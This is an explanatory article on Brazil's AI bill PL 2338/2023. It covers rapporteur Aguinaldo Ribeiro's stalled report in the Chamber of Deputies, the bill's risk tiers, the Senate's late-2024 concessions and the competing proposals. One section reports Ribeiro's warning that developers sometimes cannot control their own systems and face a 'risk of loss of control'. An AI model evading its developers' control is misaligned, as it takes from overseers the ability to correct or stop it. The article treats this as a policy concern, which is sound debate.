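# Aguinaldo Ribeiro and Brazil's AI bill in the Chamber of Deputies

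## Who is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, and what is his task on Brazil's AI bill?

Aguinaldo Ribeiro is a Brazilian federal deputy from the north-eastern state of Paraíba and a member of Progressistas (PP), a centre-right party. Since May 2025 he has been the rapporteur (*relator*) of bill PL 2338/2023 in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's Congress. The bill would set general rules for artificial intelligence and impose stricter legal duties the more harm a system's use could cause. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, but it must also pass the Chamber to become law. Ribeiro's task is to write the report (*parecer*) recommending a text to his colleagues, and the Chamber is waiting for it. As far as news coverage shows, he had still not filed it by early December 2026, a year after the committee's first deadline.

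Ribeiro has sat in the Chamber since 2011. He was minister of cities under President Dilma Rousseff and has served as majority leader in Congress. In 2026 DIAP, which monitors Congress for trade unions, again put him on its yearly list of the most influential legislators, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo Ribeiro reafirma protagonismo nacional e é reconhecido mais uma vez* (2026). PB Agora, a news site in his home state, covers him flatteringly, but DIAP compiles the list.

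His best-known work is the tax reform of 2023, a constitutional amendment to replace five taxes on consumption with a value-added tax and a specific tax on certain goods and services. Brazilian politicians had argued about such a reform for almost 40 years. Ribeiro was the Chamber's rapporteur, and before the first vote, in July 2023, he helped lead tense negotiations with governors, mayors and business, according to Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers Congress. According to the same report, the government also released R$7.5 billion over two days so that the vote could go ahead. The money was for parliamentary amendments, which are budget funds that legislators direct to projects of their choice.

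### How a Senate bill moves through the Chamber

An ordinary bill in Brazil needs the approval of both houses. A senator proposed PL 2338/2023, so it started in the Senate and the Chamber reviews it. The Chamber can pass the Senate text unchanged, which sends the bill to the president to sign or veto, or reject it, which ends the bill. If the Chamber changes the text, the Constitution requires the bill to go back to the Senate, where senators vote only on the changes. They can accept or refuse them, in whole or in part, but cannot write new ones.

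Almost everyone expects the third route. In a Senado Federal transcript of the debate on the bill, one speaker took it for granted that the Chamber would change such a complex text and send it back to the Senate.

As rapporteur, Ribeiro can recommend that the committee approve the Senate text, reject it, amend particular articles or adopt a full replacement, known as a *substitutivo*. He also gives an opinion on the amendments that other deputies propose. The committee votes on his report, then the full Chamber votes, and either can overrule him. His influence comes from writing the draft that deputies start from, because whatever he leaves out stays out unless a majority votes to put it back. In June 2026, for example, he asked Congress to give priority to a separate bill with incentives for investment in data centres, but ruled out adding those incentives to the AI bill (Sobreira, 2026,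 *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*).

This job differs from the tax reform, and is harder in one respect, because of the order in which the two houses vote. The tax reform started in the Chamber, which passed it on 7 July 2023. The Senate then changed it and returned it to the deputies in November, according to a study of the two versions on gov.br, the federal government's site. A constitutional amendment doesn't need the president's signature, but both houses must pass the same text. So Ribeiro deleted some of the Senate passages that lacked agreement. Because the deputies only made cuts, both houses had already approved the remaining text and it did not have to go back to the Senate, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova reforma tributária e texto segue para promulgação*, published after the final vote on 15 December 2023.

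Ribeiro cannot use that manoeuvre on the AI bill. In an ordinary bill, a deletion counts as a change, and this time the Senate votes last. If the senators dislike Ribeiro's text, they can reject the Chamber's changes and send their own version to the president without another vote by the deputies. But the AI bill needs only a majority of the deputies present to pass the Chamber, whereas the tax reform needed 308 of the 513 votes, twice.

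### From the jurists' draft to the special committee

In 2022 the Senate appointed a committee of jurists to draft AI legislation. Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records that the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva chaired its first meeting on 30 March. The jurists delivered their draft that December, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023.

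A temporary Senate committee took over the bill. On 17 August 2023 it elected Carlos Viana as chair, and Viana named Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, according to a Senado Federal record. Gomes belongs to the Liberal Party, the party of former president Jair Bolsonaro. (The party also goes by the initials PL, which in a bill's name stand for *projeto de lei*, or bill.)

The bill took another sixteen months to reach a vote. Brasil de Fato (2024), a left-wing newspaper, counted almost 200 amendments before the bill left the committee. The dispute near the end was over passages that required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes removed some passages, government and opposition struck a deal, and the committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024 by symbolic vote, a procedure for agreed texts that doesn't record individual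 votes. The Senado Federal log of the bill shows that amendment number 244 arrived on 10 December, the day the full Senate approved the text.

The bill reached the Chamber in March 2025. On 4 April the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, who is also from Paraíba, ordered the creation of a special committee, a temporary body that examines one bill in place of the several permanent committees that would otherwise review it. Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025) gives it 34 full members. The list Motta signed on 29 April left some seats vacant but included six deputies from Bolsonaro's party and five from the federation led by President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's Workers' Party. Any text that both groups could support would have little trouble passing the full Chamber.

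Under the Chamber's rules, a committee's chair names its rapporteur, but the leadership had already settled on Ribeiro. On 6 May, two weeks before the committee first met, Congresso em Foco (2025) reported that he would be rapporteur and that Luísa Canziani, a deputy from Paraná, would be chair. In an interview with Congresso em Foco (2025) the next day, Canziani promised a more technical and pluralistic debate than the bill had had so far.

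The committee opened on 20 May 2025 and unanimously elected Canziani as chair. The three vice-chairs came from Novo (a free-market party), the Workers' Party and the Liberal Party. Canziani said the committee would not merely follow the Senate text and would avoid regulating digital platforms, a separate and more bitterly disputed issue.

At the same meeting, Ribeiro said he wanted to work with the Senate, the bill's author, the Senate's rapporteur and the federal government so that the two houses would agree. He wanted a forward-looking text with broad majority support, to avoid later changes in the Senate. He also thought regulating AI might be a bigger challenge than the tax reform. This account comes from Brownpipe's AI-generated, human-reviewed summary of a report by the Chamber's news agency, so it is good evidence for his points but not for his exact words.

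This was a reasonable plan given the procedure. A large majority in the Chamber does not bind the Senate, but much the same parties sit in both houses, and senators are less likely to undo a text that their own party's deputies have backed. The plan works even better if the senators have agreed to the changes in advance. Its drawback is that it gives the Senate and the government a good deal of control over the Chamber's timetable.

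### The work plan and the first missed deadline

Brownpipe gives the committee a deadline of ten plenary sessions for its opinion, while Congresso em Foco wrote that special committees usually run for about forty, with extensions possible. Both figures reflect the Chamber's rules, which allow ten sessions for priority bills and forty for ordinary ones. Neither limit had much effect, and the committee's own schedule, Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), which Ribeiro presented on 27 May, ran to the end of the year.

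The plan provided for ten public hearings between 10 June and 9 September 2025, most of them with guests from civil society, government, universities and companies. The first would cover definitions of AI and models of regulation. Two were planned on the balance between fundamental rights and innovation, and two on infrastructure, public support and regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test products under a regulator's supervision. Another two would address generative AI and copyright, with publishers, artists and the culture ministry invited. One would cover national competitiveness, and another would cover AI in public services and critical infrastructure.

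Oversight also had just one, on 15 July, about the proposed national system for AI regulation and governance (SIA). The guests were to include existing regulators and the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority.

Five regional seminars followed the hearings, as did an international one with possible guests from the European Union, the United States, China, Britain, South Korea and India. Ribeiro was to finish his report by 25 November 2025, and the committee was to debate it and vote in November and December.

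The hearings overran a little. *Informação Técnica*, by Carneiro and Fernandes, two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, summarises one held on 16 September, a week after the last date in the plan. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025), a study for the research group Data Privacy Brasil, covers the process up to 30 September. The deadline of 25 November passed without a report, and the committee did not vote in 2025. The few weeks' slippage in the hearings explains little of the delay.

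### The government's companion bill

Late in 2025 the federal government sent Congress a second bill, PL 6237/2025, on the AI oversight system. The ANPD would coordinate oversight, while sector regulators would keep responsibility for AI in their own fields.

The second bill comes from the president and covers ground already in the Senate text, to avoid a constitutional problem. In Brazil only the president may propose laws that create or restructure bodies of the federal executive, and PL 2338/2023 is a senator's bill. If Congress gave the ANPD new duties through that bill alone, opponents could ask the Supreme Court to strike those articles down. The court has held that a president's later signature does not cure this kind of defect.

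The second text gives the oversight system a safer legal basis, but Ribeiro now has to make his report fit it. It would be a poor result if Congress passed a law full of duties without a secure authority to enforce them, or set up the authority without passing the law. The second text also gave the government a more direct part in the negotiation than it would have had over a senator's bill.

### Why the vote slipped in 2026

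A new timetable gave the dates 19 and 27 May 2026, but those also passed without a vote. In an interview in early June, Motta said he would work for a committee vote by 9 June and a floor vote afterwards. PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026) gave the end of the month as the target. On 7 June, Sobreira's (2026) preview of the week in Congress, *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda*, listed the bill among the main agenda items.

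Two days later Motta called off the vote, saying that Ribeiro's report was still in preparation and that the bill could move only after talks with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Lins (2026) also reported the need for Senate talks in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*.

The two reasons are probably connected, so the first is not necessarily a complaint about a slow rapporteur. Ribeiro had said from the start that he wanted an agreement with the Senate before the Chamber voted, and he could hardly finish the text without knowing what the senators would accept. Still, he had had a year, and Motta, the Chamber's president, had spoken optimistically about a June vote only days before. This suggests that Motta either expected a deal that fell through or did not know how far off it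 was. His public explanation does not identify the articles in dispute. Many companies opposed the Senate text, and the senators would have to accept any concession to those companies.

After June, the vote was pushed back until after Brazil's October general elections, because deputies spend the months before an election campaigning in their states. Ribeiro kept the role, and on 25 August, in the middle of the campaign, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described him as the bill's rapporteur and reported on his interest in the digital economy.

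### What the end of the legislature changes

After Lula won re-election in the runoff of 25 October, Ribeiro called for political dialogue, institutional stability and fiscal responsibility, according to PB Agora's *Reeleição de Lula* (2026). On 25 November he took part in events in Brasília on AI governance, cybersecurity and digital infrastructure (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo Ribeiro debate governança da inteligência artificial e cibersegurança durante fórum*, 2026). On 3 December he spoke on a panel about the legal aspects of AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (PB Agora, *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global*, 2026).

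This legislature has little time left to vote on the bill. Congress's working year ends on 22 December, and the newly elected deputies take office on 1 February 2027.

The bill should survive the change of legislature. The Chamber's internal rules shelve many unfinished bills when a legislature ends, but they exempt bills from the Senate and from the executive, including PL 6237/2025. The special committee will end with the legislature, as all temporary committees do, and so will Ribeiro's appointment as rapporteur. The next president of the Chamber would have to create a new committee or find another route to the floor, and somebody would have to name a rapporteur, who could be Ribeiro again if he has a seat. Three of Paraíba's sitting federal deputies lost their seats on 4 October, according to PB Agora's *Veja quem foram os três deputados federais e oito estaduais da Paraíba* (2026). After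 the runoff, Ribeiro set out an agenda for dialogue in Congress, which suggests that he expects to be there but does not confirm his own election result.

Whoever gets the job will negotiate with different legislators. Grandi (2026) reports in *Relator quer votar regulamentação das big techs ainda neste ano* that the opposition will have a majority among the deputies and senators who take office in 2027. The article is about another bill, on large technology companies, whose rapporteur wanted a vote before the new members arrived. The Senate matters most for the AI bill because it has the final vote on any changes the Chamber makes. Two thirds of Senate seats were up for election in October, so many of the senators who vote on the Chamber's version may not have helped pass the original.

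## How does the bill sort AI systems by risk, and what is disputed?

The bill regulates AI by use, so the same technique can carry very different obligations in different applications. It prohibits uses with excessive risk, allows high-risk uses under stricter duties, and imposes much lighter ones on all other uses. Much of the debate since 2024 has been about which uses belong in which category and who can reclassify them.

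The Chamber received almost exactly the text that the Senate's committee approved on 5 December 2024. The official log, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows that the full Senate changed only some wording in article 44. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) covers the committee's version in detail, so it is a good guide to the Senate text. Zanatta and Rielli write for Data Privacy Brasil, which contributed to the jurists' original draft and wanted the bill to pass.

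### The categories and their duties

Companies classify their own systems first. Under article 12, a company may carry out a preliminary assessment, a short, voluntary self-assessment of the system's risk, before putting the system on the market or into use. If the authorities later penalise the company, they may count the assessment in its favour. A company that skips the assessment must still meet the duties for high-risk systems if they apply, but it is less likely to know that they do.

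Article 13 lists the prohibited uses. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing for deputies by a coalition of more than 50 civil society organisations, reproduces the article in full. It prohibits AI for:

- inducing people to act in ways that harm health, safety or other fundamental rights, or exploiting their vulnerabilities to that end
- judging people's personality or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit a crime
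- producing or spreading child sexual abuse material
- scoring of citizens by public authorities to decide their access to goods and services, if the scoring is illegitimate or disproportionate
- autonomous weapons
- identifying people remotely and in real time by their faces or other biometrics in places open to the public

The last ban has four exceptions, which cover a lot of what police would want facial recognition for. Police may use the banned systems in criminal investigations with a judge's prior authorisation; to find victims and missing people or respond to grave threats to life; to catch people in the act of crimes that carry more than two years in prison; and to recapture fugitives or carry out warrants.

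Other bans are also weaker than they look. Article 1 exempts systems that are solely for national defence, so the ban on autonomous weapons may barely affect the armed forces. The first three bans in the list apply to systems "with the purpose of" doing what is prohibited, and purpose is hard to prove. Eduardo Gomes, the Senate's rapporteur, apparently meant to avoid this problem in the ban concerning child sexual abuse material. He wrote in his *Complementação de Voto*, which explains the draft of 28 November 2024, that this ban would apply whatever the company's intention. But in the Senate text, the phrase "with the purpose of" still applies to it.

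Article 14 lists the high-risk uses, which include running critical infrastructure such as water and electricity networks, selecting and grading students, hiring and dismissing workers, deciding who qualifies for essential services, prioritising emergency calls, helping judges establish facts and apply the law, driving vehicles in public areas, and assisting medical diagnosis. The list also covers police analysis of large datasets, emotion recognition and border admission. Several uses count as high-risk only under certain conditions. Educational software, for example, counts only if it is a determining factor in selecting students or in decisive evaluations of their progress.

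One item in Article 14 conflicts with the bans in Article 13. It classifies as high-risk, and so allows, systems that administrative authorities use to predict offences by profiling individuals. Article 13 prohibits predicting crime from someone's personality, characteristics or past behaviour. It is hard to see how an authority could use the systems Article 14 allows without breaking this ban, and Ribeiro's report should settle which rule applies.

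Article 15 lets the authorities add new high-risk uses to the list according to how likely and how severe the harm is. Before they do, Article 16 requires public participation and a study of the regulation's likely impact. Sector regulators, such as the central bank for finance, can also list uses in their own markets that are not high-risk. The ANPD makes the rules for activities that have no regulator.

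The main duty for high-risk uses is an algorithmic impact assessment, under article 25. It must cover the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, measures to reduce harm and whether those measures work. Companies choose their own method within criteria the authorities set, and the conclusions become public except for trade secrets. High-risk systems also need documentation, testing and safeguards against discriminatory bias.

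General-purpose systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, are hard to sort by risk because their developers can't foresee every use. The bill requires these developers to do the preliminary assessment that is optional for others. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning potential harm from general-purpose and generative systems with a significant effect on fundamental rights. Gomes described this concept as a filter, so that the added duties would not fall on every general-purpose model. Systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also attach an identifier that lets people check where the content came from, as far as the technology allows.

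Article 50 sets the penalties, which run from a warning to suspension of the system. Fines can reach R$50 million per violation, and a private company's fine cannot exceed 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil.

### An example: ranking job applicants

Under the bill, a software firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants from their CVs is the developer. A supermarket chain that uses the tool to decide whom to interview is the *aplicador*, the party that uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit. If the chain had commissioned the tool to run under its own brand, it would also be the developer.

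The preliminary assessment is optional for both companies. A company that does one should first check the bans. Ranking CVs is not prohibited, but using applicants' personalities to predict whether they would steal from the till probably is, because article 13 does not limit its ban on predicting crime from personality to the police.

They would then find hiring in article 14, which covers recruitment, screening and the evaluation of candidates. FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), a guide to the bill from the industry federation of Minas Gerais, gives its members the same reading. Unlike the item on education, the hiring item doesn't require the system to be decisive, so the chain could not easily avoid this classification by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final choice. Gomes rejected a similar argument about courts, arguing that people may trust an AI system's output without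 questioning it properly.

The developer has to document how the tool works, test its reliability, look for discriminatory bias in the data and the rankings, and give the chain enough information to use the tool properly. It is also the obvious party to carry out the impact assessment, because article 25 assigns this to whoever introduces the high-risk system or puts it into circulation on the market.

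The employer's duties concern its use of the tool, because the chain knows which jobs it is filling, who applies and whether its recruiters ever look past the top ten names. It has to oversee that use, keep records and act on signs of bias, such as a ranking that pushes down women who have taken time out of work. Whether it also owes an impact assessment is less clear. Article 25 names both developers and *aplicadores* and adjusts the duty to each one's role, but a chain that only uses a bought tool isn't obviously putting anything on the market. Ribeiro could reduce employers' need for legal advice by making this explicit. If the chain does owe an assessment, it can ask the developer for the necessary information, subject to trade secrets.

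Under Article 5, which applies at every level of risk, a job applicant must be able to learn that she is dealing with an AI system, and she has rights to privacy and to protection from unlawful discrimination. Because hiring is high-risk, Article 6 also gives her the right to a free explanation of the ranking in simple language, the right to contest the ranking and ask for a review, and the right to have a human review the decision. Trade secrets can limit the explanation, and the state of the technology can limit all three rights.

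Brazil's data protection law already lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing. The chain could argue that its decisions don't qualify because a recruiter reads the list. The bill closes much of that gap by covering recommendations and predictions as well as decisions.

Hiring has no sector regulator comparable to the central bank, so the ANPD would probably write the detailed rules. The labour ministry would help with guidelines on AI and work, but guidelines are not enforceable rights for workers.

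### What the Senate changed in late 2024

The bill had stronger rules for workers until its last weeks in the Senate. Brasil de Fato reported that an earlier attempt to vote on Gomes's report had failed because of lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and resistance from the right. It named Google and Meta among the opponents. On 28 November 2024, Gomes presented a softer version.

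According to Zanatta and Rielli, he removed provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments at the CNI's request. Senator Marcos Rogério, who wanted to cut the worker protections further, argued that they created excessive bureaucracy and could hinder AI adoption. Union organisations disagreed. Data Privacy Brasil (2024) urged the Senate not to give in to private interest groups.

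Amendment 140, from Senator Izalci Lucas, would have removed the hiring rule by deleting the item on employment from the high-risk list, along with two worker provisions elsewhere. In his written explanation, Gomes rejected it and four amendments by Senator Mecias de Jesus, most of which would have strengthened protection for workers. In the version he read to the committee on the same day, he accepted all five in part. By December the log no longer listed any of them as accepted. Employment stayed on the high-risk list, but the rules on layoffs and participation were not restored. The CNI's success therefore matters less for the supermarket's applicants than for its current staff.

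Gomes made other concessions in November. He turned the preliminary assessment from a legal obligation into a good practice, in partial response to an amendment from Senator Mara Gabrilli that dealt mainly with health. He also dropped large-scale use from the criteria for adding new high-risk systems, arguing that most AI systems train on large amounts of data, so the criterion could cover too many of them. This is a poor reason because the number of people a system affects is separate from the amount of data used to train it, and a biased hiring tool does more damage in a thousand companies than in one.

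The December changes concerned speech. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes deleted two passages on information integrity, roughly the idea that people should have access to reliable and diverse information, at the opposition's request. Under one, authorities had to consider risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism when classifying systems as high-risk. The other, former article 31, required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including risks to fundamental rights and the environment, before selling a system.

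Gomes justified the changes as a defence of freedom of expression. Supporters of the deletions feared that officials could use a vague standard of integrity to control speech. But the cuts went well beyond that concern. They also removed a developer's duty to look for environmental harm, which has little to do with censorship, and dropped risks to freedom of expression from the classification criteria.

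Social media's recommendation algorithms also came off the high-risk list, another demand from opposition senators. Under a new article 77, only a specific law may regulate the circulation of online content where freedom of expression is at stake, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend posts. This gives the platforms more lasting protection than the deletion alone would, because the ANPD would find it hard to add those algorithms later under article 15.

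The compromise gathered unusually broad support. When Gomes presented the final version, he cited the backing of Febraban (the banks' federation), São Paulo's industry federation, the private health sector and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. Their support is an argument for keeping the compromise unchanged, though several of these groups wanted more than they got.

### What the Chamber heard in 2025

The special committee was still collecting views in late 2025. Carneiro and Fernandes summarised its seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November, the day before Ribeiro's report was due. By then, two detailed sets of proposals from rights groups had been circulating for months.

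Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants the preliminary assessment to be compulsory again. It argues that a company can't follow rules that depend on its level of risk unless it works out what that level is. It responds to the objection that this would slow innovation by saying that the bill already excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The coalition would also let sector authorities simplify or waive the assessment for small companies and startups. But it would keep the duties on their high-risk products, because otherwise large groups could leave risky development to startups and buy them afterwards.

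This seems a sensible compromise. The assessment is supposed to be short, and most companies would find that they have few further obligations. Opponents in the Senate wanted to delete the assessment altogether. Gomes refused because he considered it important for sorting systems by risk, but he made it optional.

The case for a lighter regime is mostly about cost. FIEMG supports limiting the right to human review to high-risk systems because reviewing every automated decision could be expensive and complex, though it admits that other systems can also affect people significantly. The same reasoning favours a short high-risk list, since each addition brings more documents, assessments and reviews. Gomes partly supported a lighter regime, preferring regulation that acts more after the fact and criticising the European Union's approach as disproportionate and static. Rights groups answer that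 by the time such regulation acts, a rejected applicant or a wrongly arrested man has already been harmed.

The sides disagree more sharply about facial recognition. During the Senate debate, Mecias de Jesus proposed deleting the ban on real-time identification, and Gomes replied that such systems make errors, especially with marginalised groups. Coalizão Direitos na Rede uses much the same evidence to demand that the ban's exceptions be removed, citing cases of Brazilians whom police detained after false matches. It adds that the bill does not specify which risk level or duties apply to the excepted uses. However, the coalition's replacement wording prohibits real-time identification "for public security purposes", a limit the Senate's ban does not have. Read literally, the change would stop the police from using it but allow shops and shopping centres to scan their customers.

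The coalition would also move emotion recognition and crime prediction by profiling to the prohibited list. It says facial features do not reliably show what people feel, and that predictive systems reproduce racism. Its change on crime prediction would at least remove the contradiction between articles 13 and 14.

It then asks deputies to restore two uses to the high-risk list. The first is credit scoring, because unfair discrimination can deny people credit they need to exercise other rights. Restoring it would impose new duties on the banks, whose federation backed the Senate's version without it. The second is large-scale recommendation of content designed to maximise the time people spend online. The coalition insists that this would regulate an AI system, not platforms. That distinction is unlikely to persuade many opponents, since the duties would fall on the same few companies and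 the committee's chair had promised to keep platform regulation out of the bill.

Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) focuses more on how the duties would work. It proposes that the law set a minimum method for impact assessments, with four stages: preparation, identifying the risks, reducing them and monitoring. The Senate text leaves much of this to later regulation. If one regulator takes a year to issue its rules and another takes four, companies in different sectors will face the same law at different times, and a company acting in good faith could be penalized for choosing the wrong method.

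Gomes had resisted prescriptive detail on another point because it might make the law obsolete, and he strengthened the sector regulators' role in impact assessments. Both concerns are reasonable, but four general stages would hardly restrict regulators.

The organisation also wants affected people to take part in the assessments, directly or through civil society groups. In the supermarket example, an association of disabled people could object to how the tool treats gaps in a CV before the chain starts using it. Gomes's November draft put public participation after the assessment, which spares companies delay, but the system may already be rejecting people by the time outsiders comment.

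## What has Ribeiro said about AI risk and how to regulate it?

Ribeiro often speaks about AI, mostly at conferences and in general terms. He worries that companies struggle to control their own systems and that ordinary legislation is too slow for the technology. He has said much less about what the law should prohibit or require.

His role as rapporteur partly explains this. At a hearing of the special committee on 10 September 2025, he joked that a rapporteur is there to listen and that he should have kept quiet. The official transcript, Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), is the best evidence of his thinking because it records him speaking at length to officials, researchers and representatives of journalists and artists. He made several of his other main statements at the Brasília Summit, a recurring event run by the business leaders' group Lide. Those statements reached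 the public through short news reports.

### Loss of control

Ribeiro made his strongest statement about AI risk on 11 November 2026, at the ninth Brasília Summit. According to Borges (2026), in *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*, he cited episodes at large technology companies as examples of the risks of rapid AI development. He said the companies themselves sometimes have difficulty controlling how their systems work, and that leaders of large AI companies, including in the United States, had expressed concern about the effects of this speed and "the risk of loss of control". Borges's article, in a newspaper that co-hosted the event, doesn't identify the episodes or the leaders.

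Most of the Brazilian debate is about harm from systems that companies or the police choose to use, such as biased hiring or a false facial recognition match. Rules for employers and the police don't help much when a developer can't control its own system, because the system won't reliably follow anyone's instructions.

Ribeiro had also spoken about control at the hearing in September 2025, but in the sense of jurisdiction. He said that nobody controls AI because it has no borders and connects a person in China with one in Brazil. At the same hearing, Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders said that AI invents sources and creates disinformation. Ribeiro rejected the idea that AI invents things by itself. He replied that, for now, he believed there would always be a human giving the command, with a CPF (a Brazilian taxpayer number) behind every invention, though he allowed that science fiction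 might one day come true.

These remarks support different laws, though they don't strictly contradict each other. If there is always a person behind the harm, the law can concentrate on finding and punishing that person, but if companies can't fully control what they build, the law needs to impose duties on developers before they release a system. In reply to him, Barbosa made a simpler argument for such duties. She agreed that users should be responsible for scams and abuse, but pointed out that developers can stop a system from producing sexual deepfakes of children. She is right, and her argument holds whether the user or the system is considered the image's creator.

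Ribeiro's November remarks are good evidence that he takes loss of control seriously, but they don't show what he would do about it. The obvious place to act is the Senate text's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, where he could, for example, require developers to show before release that they can stop a system and limit what it does. But neither the September transcript nor press accounts of his later speeches show him proposing this or any other specific duty for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

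### Human responsibility

In the same November speech, Ribeiro said that the internet can be used for good or evil and that the human person must remain central. He said "we cannot delegate to the machine" what is our own responsibility. The bill's official summary similarly bases the ethical use of AI on the centrality of the human person.

Read strictly, the principle would stop judges, doctors and employers from leaving important decisions to software, which the Senate text's right to human review already partly does. The principle could also be read more loosely, as mainly advice to citizens to behave better.

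Ribeiro's remarks in September 2025 leaned towards the looser reading. He argued that criminals can use AI for scams because Brazilian society is susceptible to them, and that the corruption of values damages a society more than financial corruption does. Ribeiro, who is a musician, also said that natural intelligence was already producing plenty of rubbish music.

He took a similar view of jobs, saying that job losses don't depend on regulation because they come from changes in social relations. His examples were Uber and the delivery app iFood, which people started using long before anyone tried to regulate them. This is only partly convincing, because although a law can't do much about people's preference for a cheaper service, it can determine how much warning workers get and whether they have a say. Unions that want to restore the Senate's deleted provisions on mass layoffs have little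 reason to be encouraged by his answer.

He also suggested that people should have to identify themselves when they use apps or upload content. This could keep children out, help trace illegal material, and stop society from always delegating its responsibilities to companies. He wondered aloud about using face scans, which many Brazilians already accept when they enter a building. He stressed that he was not announcing anything for his text. A face scan at login is very different from the remote, real-time identification that the bill restricts, so the suggestion isn't evidence of his view on police facial recognition.

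### Rules, bans and the high-risk list

At the September hearing, Ribeiro described himself as a defender of regulating everything, by which he meant creating rules rather than prohibiting or restricting things. He said that neighbours need rules and so does his own family. He complained that people now treat any proposed regulation as an attack on citizens' rights. He also wanted Brazil to regulate AI immediately, because he thought much of the trouble with social media came from not regulating it at the start.

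The Senate text bans AI uses that it classes as "excessive risk". At the hearing, Ribeiro's only comment on the bans was that this term might need improvement, because he would call those uses "unacceptable". That would match the usual European Union term for banned uses, but it wouldn't change anyone's duties. Still, the comment suggests that he accepts a prohibited category in principle, despite his preference for rules over bans.

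Ribeiro said less about the high-risk list. While going through his notes at the hearing, he mentioned other people's requests to change article 14, which contains the list, and to delete article 77, which leaves the regulation of online content to a separate law. He endorsed neither. In the hearing transcript and the press accounts of his speeches, he takes no position on whether hiring should stay on the list, whether credit scoring should return to it or whether companies should have to assess their systems' risk in advance.

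Ribeiro did commit to what he called symmetry. Where the AI law overlaps with other regulation, he wants the same standards to apply, so that people don't face different interpretations under different laws. The aim is sensible, but the Senate bill's design makes it difficult because the sector regulators could easily disagree.

### Did generative AI overtake the bill?

Ribeiro's favourite example of the speed of change is generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. At the third Brasília Summit, on 30 September 2025, he said that it already existed when the bill reached the Chamber and that it "completely changes" the outlook people had when discussions began. *País segue na retaguarda da IA* (Strickland, Yamamoto and Mac Cord, 2025) reports that he had returned rather astonished from a visit to Silicon Valley.

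Ribeiro is right about the bill's beginning, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, days before the jurists delivered their draft. But three weeks before the summit, he had gone further, repeating a speaker's point from the hearing that generative AI did not yet exist during the bill's "conception" and voting. When the Senate voted in December 2024, ChatGPT had been available for two years and the senators had written rules for it.

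Articles 29 to 33 of the Senate text set duties for general-purpose and generative AI, including risk assessment, documentation and publishing summaries of training data. These duties also apply to free and open models. IBM's representative, Jonathan Goudinho, complained at the hearing of 16 September 2025 that they were too extensive, according to Carneiro and Fernandes's summary. Article 19, which a Câmara dos Deputados document quotes, requires an identifier for synthetic content.

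João Brant, the federal government's secretary for digital policy, told Ribeiro at the 10 September hearing that the bill did not do enough against deepfakes. He suggested banning fake intimate images of people who had not consented, and having the identifier include information about the consent of the person shown. He also wanted the law to protect satire and parody.

At the same hearing, the researcher Diogo Cortiz gave a better example for Ribeiro's argument than Ribeiro did. Article 62 requires developers to disclose the protected works they use in development. They can do this for training data, because they know what they collected. The duty fits much less well when a system searches the web while answering a question, as many now do, because what it retrieves depends on what the user asks.

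Some of the bill's vocabulary is also outdated and will confuse people. It uses *agente de IA* (AI agent) for companies that develop, distribute or use AI, which can include a supermarket chain. Virgílio Almeida, an emeritus professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, told the committee that the industry now uses the term for systems that make decisions and act without human intervention.

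The Senate text needs updating, but Ribeiro doesn't have to start from scratch on generative AI. Deciding how to keep the next version from going out of date in the same way will be harder.

### The "living law"

Ribeiro proposes regulating AI through a *lei viva*, or living law. He presented the idea on a panel about technological sovereignty and innovation at the Lisbon Forum, an annual conference in Portugal that draws many Brazilian politicians, judges and executives. PB Agora reported it on 3 June in *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). In Brasília that November, Ribeiro argued that governance needs flexible mechanisms for frequent updates because traditional legislation can't permanently keep up with technological change. In Borges's account, he did not specify who would make the updates or which parts of the law they could change.

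Whether a living law is a good idea depends on those details. Congress could make the updates itself, but it has been working on this bill since May 2023, so updates would be infrequent. It could require a review every few years, but that wouldn't make Congress vote faster. A living law would probably mean that Congress sets the principles and regulators update the specific rules.

Much of the Senate text already works this way. Regulators could add high-risk uses and would set the details of identifiers for synthetic content. If Ribeiro only wants regulators to be able to respond to new systems, he could keep most of these provisions and improve the wording.

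It is less clear whether regulators could also change the bans. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) reads article 13 as allowing additions to the list of bans but not removals. However, the explicit power to add uses, in article 15, applies to high-risk uses. If a regulator banned a company's product, the company would almost certainly argue in court that only Congress can do that. Ribeiro could prevent years of litigation by specifying in his text whether regulators can change the bans.

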